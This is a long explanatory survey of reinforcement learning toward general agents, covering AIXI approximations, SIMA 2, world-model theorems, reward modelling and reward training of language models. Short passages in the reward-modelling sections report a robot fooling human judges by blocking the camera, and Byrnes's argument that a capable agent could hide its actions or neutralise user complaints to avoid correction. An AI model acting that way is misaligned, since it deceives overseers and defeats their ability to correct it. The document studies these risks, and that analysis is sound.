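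Even here, a mixture over all possible mazes was too large to compute, since a 6×6 grid with just two kinds of tile has about 70 billion versions. Aslanides and colleagues instead gave the agent one of two smaller sets of hypotheses. In the first, only the location of the reward tile is unknown, which leaves 100 possibilities. In the second, the agent also has to learn the walls and rewards.

The agent that knew less received more reward because it had more to learn, so it explored more and was less likely to get stuck. But it could still stop exploring too early. In a 20×20 maze with more than one reward tile, it explored much of the area, then settled on a mediocre tile although a better one existed. Theorists had already proved that AIXI is prone to this failure, and here it occurred without a specially constructed prior.

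Thompson sampling has the better theoretical guarantee, but it did worse than AIXI in the maze. The guarantee concerns the infinite future and is evidently a poor guide to performance in the first few hundred steps. Thompson sampling acts on one hypothesis at a time, such as "the rewarding tile is in the far corner", so it tends to walk to one tile and wait there. If that tile is more than six steps away, the reward is beyond the planning horizon and the agent has no reason to go. AIXI keeps moving, because each unrewarded visit makes it more likely that the reward is on an unvisited tile. The gap narrowed when both agents had a longer horizon and equal computing time.

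A knowledge-seeking agent, of the kind Ring and Orseau favoured, explored over 90% of one maze within 440 steps. It found the reward tile early and walked past it, as one would expect of an agent that rewards cannot direct.

Short planning horizons limited all these agents. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value, but the planner looked only six steps ahead. Computing limits thus made the agents plan over a much shorter period than their stated goals required.

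### Better features and cheaper decisions

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, tried to widen the agent's range of hypotheses. In their version, a branch of the tree can depend on any yes-or-no question about the history, not just on a recent bit. For an epidemic, the question might be whether infections have risen for a week. The agent starts with a large set of these questions, tests random subsets of them, and keeps those that often help to predict rewards. It uses a lower threshold for rare rewards, because it would otherwise discard the questions that predict them.

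Yang-Zhao and colleagues applied the agent to controlling epidemics that spread through large networks of contacts, a much more realistic task than Tiger. They called the agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far. Its drawback is that people have to supply the language in which it forms its questions. Twenty years after Hutter defined AIXI, they still considered it an open problem whether a good practical approximation exists.

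To reduce the computation needed for planning, Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI, their model-free agent. It uses context trees to predict its own returns, so it needs no search. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. For the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward on all three.

The comparison tested speed and doesn't show that AIQI ends up with a better policy. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW only 40 simulations per action on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500, and stopped it after 10,000 steps, while AIQI ran for 100,000. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

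### A crude general intelligence or just a loop

In 2014, people argued heatedly online about whether a program like MC-AIXI-CTW was a general intelligence. One side said it already was, though a terribly inefficient one, and that only engineering remained. They argued that AIXI had reduced the vague problem of intelligence to predicting sequences and choosing actions. Prediction is well defined, and anyone can measure progress on it by how well a program compresses data.

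Critics replied that someone with no idea how to solve a problem can still write a loop that tries every possibility. By the same reasoning, they argued, a loop over every possible brain would count as a method for resurrecting the dead, with only some engineering left to do. In their view, AIXI's formula solves none of the difficulty because it doesn't provide a fast way to find good hypotheses about a world more complicated than the machine itself.

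The objection is right about AIXItl, which loops over all short programs. It applies less well to MC-AIXI-CTW, which averages over an enormous number of trees without visiting them one by one. But Veness and colleagues got that efficiency by giving up nearly all of AIXI's hypotheses, and nobody has scaled their agent up to anything like general intelligence. The analogy with resurrection also leaves out feedback. A loop over brains provides no way to recognise the right one, whereas each of a predictor's predictions can be checked at the next step. The predictor can therefore be improved bit by bit, provided someone finds a method that works on rich hypotheses.

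### Teaching a neural network to predict like Solomonoff

Neural networks are the obvious candidate for such a method. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained them on the output of random programs. A random program is a draw from Solomonoff's prior, so a network that predicts this output as well as possible must make the same predictions as Solomonoff's weighted average. The network receives only the programs' output, so it has to infer the pattern from the symbols.

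Each program could run for at most 1,000 steps, use at most 200 memory cells and output at most 256 symbols, which got around the three infinities. The programs came from a minimal language with seven instructions. Five kinds of network were trained, each in three sizes. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 rounds of 128.

In one test, neural networks were trained on data from random context trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. Through ordinary training, the largest Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learned to predict as well as this algorithm, which Veness and colleagues had to program by hand.

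Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a loose estimate of the worst Solomonoff's method could do. All the networks beat this estimate, and larger ones generally did better, but the comparison doesn't show how far they were from the ideal. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on 15 unfamiliar tasks, including arithmetic and reversing strings. When the sequences grew from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed, and LSTMs, an older kind of network, did best. An agent modelled on AIXI would have to handle histories far longer than any in its training.

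A predictor can also do very well on average but very badly in particular environments. Li and Teng (2026) calculate how badly in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose an environment has a weight of one in a million and begins with a sequence that almost nothing else produces. A network could predict perfectly everywhere else but, after that beginning, assign a probability of one half to each of the next 10,000 bits. This would add at most 0.01 bits to its average loss on a whole sequence, so its trainers would hardly notice. In that environment, its total squared error would be about 5,000, while the ideal predictor's would be at most about 14.

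Li and Teng prove that an excess loss of η can produce extra error on the order of η/w in infinitely many environments, where w is the weight of the environment. Averaged over all environments, the extra error is only on the order of η. They constructed their worst cases, and trained networks may not fail in this way, but good benchmark scores can't rule it out. Training on more examples of a rare kind of task lowers the bound for that task, which is a reason to create such data deliberately.

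### Pretraining as half of AIXI

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues extend this idea to current language models. In their account, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, approximates Solomonoff's predictor with limited computation, and the approximation improves with scale. Theoretical work on Self-AIXI and AIQI suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. To get a general agent, developers would then add planning, for example by letting the model search through options before it acts.

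The argument gives the optimists of 2014 some support, since better prediction brought broader abilities. It also makes the problem of bad priors less serious, because a developer can choose data from the world people care about, a practical remedy that Genewein and colleagues suggest. Human text, unlike random programs, favours human tasks. But Genewein and colleagues also say that AIXI's theory has not been the main force behind modern AI, so the success of language models is at best indirect evidence for the theory.

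They call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They don't know how closely the software that turns language models into agents matches AIXI's planning, or how far models trained on reward learn to plan without it. They also list weaknesses in current models that AIXI wouldn't have, including trouble learning continually, handling very long contexts and planning reliably.

An agent that plans using a text predictor faces another difficulty, because watching others act may not teach it what its own actions would cause. Suppose doctors give a certain drug mostly to their sickest patients. A model trained on the records will correctly predict that patients who get the drug often die. A planner that treats this prediction as the drug's effect would avoid the drug even if it works. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs, so AIXI could give the drug and see what happens.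 A model trained only on medical text needs either experience of its own or enough understanding of how the records came about to work out the drug's effect.

The recipe also lacks a goal. Unlike AIXI's percepts, ordinary text contains no reward, so a developer who wants the combined system to cure a disease still has to specify how the planner should rank the predicted futures.

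## Experiments in giving trained agents goals

For most of reinforcement learning's history, researchers set an agent's goal by choosing one reward before training and keeping it. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, or DQN, learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels, with the game's score as its reward. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) recounts how AlphaZero then mastered chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, and how MuZero learned to play without knowing the rules. Although the algorithms were general, every game needed its own trained network, and nobody could ask the chess network to lose on purpose or to win without using its queen.

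DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is a later agent of the same kind. It learns a model of its environment and practises on situations that the model predicts. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and was the first program to obtain a diamond in Minecraft without learning from human examples. Getting a diamond takes thousands of actions, but Hafner and colleagues rewarded each of 12 milestones, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe, so the result doesn't show that one reward at the end would have been enough. An agent trained this way also can't switch from finding diamonds to building a house when its owner asks.

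### Making the goal an input

Goal-conditioned learning lets one agent pursue many goals by making the goal an input to the policy. Before each attempt, the trainer picks a goal, such as "parcel on table 3", and the agent gets no reward for reaching a different one. The network can reuse what it learns about driving and lifting across goals, and after training a user can choose a goal without changing the reward or retraining the agent. If the input describes each table by its position, the agent may even be able to deliver to a table it never practised with.

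An untrained agent will nearly always miss the goal, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Relabelling solves part of this problem. Suppose the warehouse robot's goal is table 3, but it puts the parcel on table 5 and gets a reward of 0. The trainer also stores a copy of the attempt with the same actions, but with "table 5" as the goal and a reward of 1. The copy is a valid example of how to reach table 5, because those actions would have led there whatever the goal was. After many relabelled attempts, the network learns how routes relate to tables in general and starts to reach table 3 when asked.

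Researchers at OpenAI published this method in 2017 as hindsight experience replay. In one test, the learner had to flip bits one at a time until a row of them matched a target. An ordinary learner failed with more than about 13 bits, while one that used relabelling succeeded with 50, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns. So an agent can sometimes learn even when the reward comes only at the end. But the method depends on the agent accidentally reaching outcomes that resemble the goals people want. If a robot never manages to lift a parcel, relabelling its failures can only teach it to leave parcels on the shelf, and a thousand failed drug experiments may contain nothing close to a cure.

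### Splitting long tasks

Hierarchical methods use two policies. A high-level policy chooses sub-goals, such as "reach aisle 4", and a low-level policy chooses the individual actions to achieve them. The low-level policy receives reward for each sub-goal it reaches, while the high-level policy receives reward for the whole task and makes far fewer decisions.

If the warehouse robot also earns a reward at the correct halfway point of a 20-step task, it can replace one search through 95 trillion sequences with two searches through about 9.8 million each.

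Good sub-goals are hard to find. A sub-goal that leads away from the solution makes the task longer, and if people have to choose every sub-goal, they are doing much of the planning themselves. Some methods learn sub-goals from reward. More recent ones take them from a language model, which has been trained on a lot of text about how people break up tasks.

### Instructions in unfamiliar worlds

DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent), from 2023, was an early test of how well a reward-trained agent handles new tasks. It trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program can vary the layout, the goal and the rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third. AdA had several attempts at each task and had to use the early ones to work out the rules. On tasks it had never seen, it improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players, without any change to its weights. AdA closely resembles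 the agent in Cohen's example of unfamiliar video games. But its goals had to be stated in the simulator's terms, such as one shape being near another, and it could act only in XLand.

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents take instructions in ordinary language and play commercial video games with a keyboard and mouse. The first version learned over 600 short skills, such as climbing a ladder, according to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* announcement (2025). Its successor, SIMA 2, is a version of Google's language model Gemini. The SIMA Team (2025) describes in *SIMA 2* how it trained the agent in two stages:

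1. **Imitation.** The model learned from recordings of people playing. In some of them, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so that the instruction always came before the action. Gemini Pro, a larger model, added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of examples.
2. **Reward.** Each task combined a saved game, an instruction and a program that checks for success, for instance by reading text on the screen. The agent earned a reward when the check succeeded.

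SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of its test tasks in the games it trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. These were mostly short tasks such as gathering wood, and some had time limits of only a few seconds, which hampered the human players. Gemini models without the extra training completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the automatically scored tasks, so understanding an instruction is not enough to carry it out. The extra training combined imitation and reward, so this gap doesn't show how much reward contributed.

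The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in two games held out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at 26 of 50 types of task, while SIMA 1 succeeded at only two (harvesting dirt and fighting a spider). In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's. People who had never played these games completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks on their first attempt. The human and agent figures for Minecraft aren't directly comparable, because the agents' figures are numbers of task types and the human figure is a percentage of attempts.

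SIMA 2 can also follow instructions unlike those in its training data. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red one. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data was entirely in English. This is good evidence against the objection that people can give an agent a goal only through training, since a user could state a new goal in a new game and SIMA 2 would pursue it without further reward.

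The evidence is weaker for goals very unlike those in training. Minecraft and ASKA involve gathering, crafting and fighting, as many of the training games do. The team also tried The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. SIMA 2 worked out how to use the device from the on-screen prompts and got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. But a person gave it one instruction after another, and so supplied most of the plan.

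SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks, with tasks that need many steps of reasoning, and with checking whether it has finished. Its memory is short because it has to respond quickly. It is also poor at combat. Hunting a deer in the game Valheim requires creeping up from downwind and then striking quickly, and the deer often escapes.

The team addressed the planning problem with a hierarchy in which Gemini Pro periodically looks at the recent video and gives SIMA 2 its next instruction. Gemini Pro also writes itself a summary, which serves as a longer memory. The two models built a campfire by following a diagram, which involved gathering materials, finding the right menu and placing the fire. This single demonstration doesn't establish how reliable the arrangement is.

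The extra training lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original Gemini model by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on a mathematics test and 19.5% on a test of difficult science questions. The team calls these reductions modest, but they would matter more in an agent meant to do science.

### Practice without human examples

A further experiment, in the game ASKA, better shows what reward can add. A Gemini model scored recordings of SIMA 2's attempts from 0 to 100, counting 50 or more as a success, and the agent then trained on its own scored attempts, without new human demonstrations. The original agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game.

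Gemini models produced both the training scores and the final scores, so the agent could have improved partly by learning what Gemini scores highly. The team also ran a version in which another Gemini model chose the tasks, and then gave the trained agent instructions by hand. This agent got much further in the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour, which is harder to explain as a quirk of the scoring.

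The team repeated the process in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from text or an image. The agent practised tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then scored higher on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. These tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, so they provide little evidence about more complicated goals.

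Google DeepMind's work in 2026 extends this approach. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) present *Genie 4*, which adds sound and more advanced physics and could give agents richer worlds to practise in. Moufarek and Bolton describe a plan to study agents in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game whose economy and alliances have developed for over 20 years. Playing it well may require planning over months and learning new skills without forgetting old ones, both of which they list as unsolved problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* offers a model that controls a humanoid robot's whole body and can coordinate with people and other robots. A robot that cooked dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen would test Loosemore's forecasts more directly than any game.

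### Why an agent with many goals must contain a model

An agent that handles all these goals with only a huge collection of habits may still have a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, a good enough collection of habits contains one.

The environments have a finite number of states, which the agent can see in full. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a series of steps or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

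For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. With δ = 0.1, for instance, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best policy would achieve 80% of the time.

Let p be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate p̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

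|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and the robot can pursue either of two goals:

- turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The robot's first turn shows which goal it is attempting. A competent robot turns right if k is 6, which gives it a 65% chance of success, and left if k is 7, which gives it a 62% chance. An observer who sees the robot switch direction between k = 6 and k = 7 can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, without watching the door or looking inside the robot's network. Repeating this for every state and action produces a complete model.

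The bound becomes tighter as the agent handles longer goals. For the sticky door and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for goals of depth 51 and 0.03 for depth 501. But for an event that happens once in a thousand times, the bound at depth 501 is about 0.002, twice the true probability, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that a rare accident is possible.

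An agent that only cares about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if it acts optimally, its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with one fixed goal, so it doesn't conflict with Kim and Lee's proof that their model-free agent can come close to optimal.

Real agents may do well on most goals and fail completely at a few, which makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem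 to environments that the agent can only partly see and to agents that choose at random. Random choices make the estimate less precise, and that version of the proof requires a failure rate below one half.

Richens and colleagues use "world model" narrowly, to mean only that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities. They don't claim that the agent consults this information when it plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators such as Genie.

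The result supports Sutton's reply to Hanson that pursuing reward can drive an agent to build a model, at least if the reward covers many goals with several steps. It doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. The result also assumes that the agent can always get back to any state, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, which are common in medicine.

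### Learning the reward from people's judgements

Goal-conditioned learning still requires a way to tell whether the agent has met its goal. A program can check for a parcel on a table, but it is much harder to write one that checks for a tidy room or a helpful answer. Reward models replace the hand-written check with a function learned from human judgements.

A common method is to show people pairs of attempts and ask which is better. The reward model gives each attempt a score, r, and the method assumes that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

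1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The agent then learns from the model's scores by ordinary reinforcement learning, so people have to judge only a small fraction of its attempts. A good backflip, like the paintings in Hutter's example, is easier to recognise than to define. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do one using about 900 human comparisons.

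Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue for this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The approach separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The agent works out which of its actions led to success, so people don't have to, and they don't need to be able to do the task themselves. By contrast, an agent that copies demonstrations will rarely do much better than its demonstrators.

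Their case rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback. They find this plausible because most people learn what others want, and because neural networks already learn vague concepts such as what counts as a picture of a cat. The second is that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They acknowledge exceptions. For example, checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, unless the agent also has to explain its answer.

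The second assumption is doubtful for "cure this disease", since a person can't judge a new drug by looking at it. Leike and colleagues propose training assistants in the same way to help people judge, then using these assistants to train more capable agents. One assistant might check the statistics in a drug trial, for example. The proposal works only if errors don't build up from one round to the next, and they say its success isn't guaranteed.

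An agent trained by fallible judges can learn to fool them, even in a simple task. In the project that produced the backflip, people also judged videos of a simulated robot learning to grasp a ball. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. SIMA 2's practice in ASKA carried a similar risk, because a language model judged its attempts from video.

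### Rewards built from measured outcomes

Silver and Sutton (2025) raise a different concern in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. When experts judge an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover a strategy better than the experts can recognise. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure what happens when the proposal is tried. For example, a cake recipe would be rated by people who had eaten the cake, not by an expert guessing from the recipe. Their concern doesn't apply to all reward models, since people can also train one by judging results.

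The world offers plenty of things to measure, including exam results, heart rates, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. But an agent that maximised just one of them would be of little use to someone with a different goal. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward that the user can steer. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and turn them into a number:

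| What the user asks for | What the reward might measure |
|---|---|
| "Improve my fitness" | Heart rate, sleep and steps taken |
| "Help me learn Spanish" | Results in Spanish exams |

The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use these reports to adjust how it selects and combines the measurements. If the fitness agent pushed its user to walk so much that they slept badly, the user could complain, and the network would give more weight to sleep. Learning would happen at two levels, with the agent maximising the measured reward and the network changing that reward to satisfy the user. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning. Silver and Sutton sketch this as one possible approach and report no experiment with it.

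Steven Byrnes agrees with them that powerful agents will learn mainly from experience, but he argues that this way of steering such agents would fail. Suppose the network can combine 100 measurements in any proportions. If a highly capable agent would do something terrible to maximise every one of these combinations, letting the user choose between them doesn't help. The fitness agent, for instance, would do best by forcing its user to exercise. It could also raise the step count by strapping the user's step counter to a dog.

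Byrnes accepts that, for now, the user would notice the dog and complain, and developers could correct the agent. He expects this to keep working for some time, but he worries about an agent that plans well enough to foresee the correction. It would treat the complaint as an obstacle and make sure that the user never found out, or that complaining had no effect. Developers could limit the agent to short-term rewards, but it would then lose the ability to pursue long-term goals, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

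He also warns against being reassured by the good behaviour of today's language models. In his view, they behave well largely because they learned from human text, and an agent that learned almost everything from reward wouldn't inherit that behaviour. He thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, since some people are both very capable and kind, but that nobody knows how to write one.

The weakest step in his argument is the premise that every combination of measurements would lead to disaster, which he supports with examples rather than a proof. The premise is most plausible for an agent with a long horizon and many ways to act, much like the agents in Cohen's argument. For a Spanish tutor that can only talk to its pupil and has no access to the exam papers, teaching may be the easiest way to raise the exam results.

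The second level of learning doesn't remove the problem for more powerful agents. Silver and Sutton note that one could regard the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward and the measurements as a means to it. The agent would then have a reason to influence the feedback, as it would with any fallible judge. An agent asked to cure a disease would need laboratories, money and years of freedom to act, so it would have far more opportunity to influence the feedback than a Spanish tutor has. SIMA 2 has trouble hunting a deer and isn't capable of outwitting its users, so it can't show whether a more powerful agent would influence their feedback.

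## Experiments on reinforcement learning in language models

After pretraining, which roughly approximates AIXI's predictor, developers train a language model with reinforcement learning by rewarding some of its answers. Researchers can often compare the same model before and after this stage, so language models provide better evidence of what reward contributes than SIMA 2 does.

### Training on checkable answers

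Much of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses questions whose answers a program can check. The model is the policy. Each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the history is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The reward arrives only after the last token.

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

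1. The model receives a question, such as a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer or a programming exercise with tests.
2. It writes several separate attempts, each with some reasoning followed by an answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The reasoning earns nothing by itself.
4. Each attempt gets a multiplier called the advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
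5. The algorithm makes every token in an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

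| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a bigger effect than a common one. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts 92% of the time. With a chance of one in a million, it would hardly ever learn anything. The robot that has never delivered a parcel has the same problem. Language models avoid it because pretraining makes some of their attempts succeed.

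Karpathy's complaint applies to this algorithm, since every token in a correct attempt gets the same advantage, including those in mistaken steps. But a mistake that usually leads to failure will appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so training over many questions should make it less likely.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on the same pretrained base. One of them, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first being trained on worked examples from people. It made 16 attempts at each question and earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

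On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. R1-Zero also learned to write much longer solutions, check its work and try alternative approaches, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. Part of the gain came from allowing longer answers, since its scores jumped when the developers doubled the maximum length.

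R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a more usable model, R1, the developers alternated between imitation and reward:

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General helpfulness (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reward only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
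| R1 Dev2 | Reward, mainly for reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of a broader set of examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reward for reasoning and general answers | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1's improvements depended heavily on what its developers rewarded. The first reinforcement learning stage raised its AIME score by 15 points and hardly changed how well it followed instructions. The last stage, which added reward models for general questions, raised helpfulness by 25.5 points and AIME by only 1.7.

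Guo and colleagues report that the base model's pretraining data already contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

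If the base model could already produce good solutions, reinforcement learning may only have made it produce them more often. Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts at each problem. A measure called pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, a measure called pass@50. If training raised its chance per attempt to 80%, its single-attempt score would rise by 75 points, but its pass@50 would rise by only eight.

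*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

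Training can raise a model's accuracy and still reduce the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. With one attempt at each, it gets one right on average, but with 256 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve all ten. If training raises its chance to 90% on seven problems and lowers it to zero on the other three, its average score rises from 10% to 63%, but it can solve only seven problems.

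Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were just guessing. They took the hardest problems that a base model had solved in one set of school-level mathematics questions, read the reasoning behind its correct answers, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that current reward training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did expand the set of problems it could solve.

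Their conclusion applied to the training methods of the time, and they left open whether much longer training would change it. A project called ProRL soon reported that longer training did change it. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ProRL trained a small model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

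#### Gains that losses conceal

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@k can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its chance per attempt is probably high enough that it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, so the model may fail other problems it could solve before.

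Researchers tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that it could solve before. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A model trained with standard GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, so they used a version that makes failed attempts less likely even without a success to compare them with.

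A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 stayed the same or rose by less than half a point. The results show that reward training doesn't have to narrow what a model can do, but they are weaker evidence that it adds much.

Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. If its chance of success per attempt is one in a thousand, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

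#### Changes in how models solve problems

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task, the training data and the base model. After training on mathematics, one model usually solved fewer mathematics problems within 1,024 attempts than before. But on BoxNet, a task where the base model rarely succeeded, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

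They also compared the strategies in the two models' solutions to 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, while the base model used 3.24. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that the base model hadn't used in any of its 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, the base model always compared pairs of items directly, while the trained model used a faster search method in 11 of its 16 attempts. The base model might still have found that method with more attempts, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

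Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, reward can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often the learner chooses each of its existing strategies. A change in pass@k alone therefore doesn't show whether training created a new strategy.

Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games, then on examples of reasoning in chess moves, and finally with rewards for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the rewards mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, they sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. They also made some wrong moves more probable, which helps explain why accuracy improved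 more than pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts. The models remained poor at finding lines of play more than five moves long.

Studies of models' internals give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning changes more than their output. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward changes a model's output without changing its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and significant by the end.

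*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) offers an explanation that fits much of this evidence. The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, showing it some digits far more often than others, and then continued training it with rewards. The network stayed close to what it had first learned, so it improved slowly on the rare digits. Training on those digits expanded what it could recognise but eventually made it forget common ones. On this account, long reward training helps most in areas where the base model is weak, because it has less to forget there.

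#### Why reliability can amount to a new ability

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because the difference between a very rare success and no success depends partly on how many attempts someone can make. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is useful only if someone can check a thousand answers. A program can check that many arithmetic answers, but nobody can run a thousand clinical trials to find the one good proposal.

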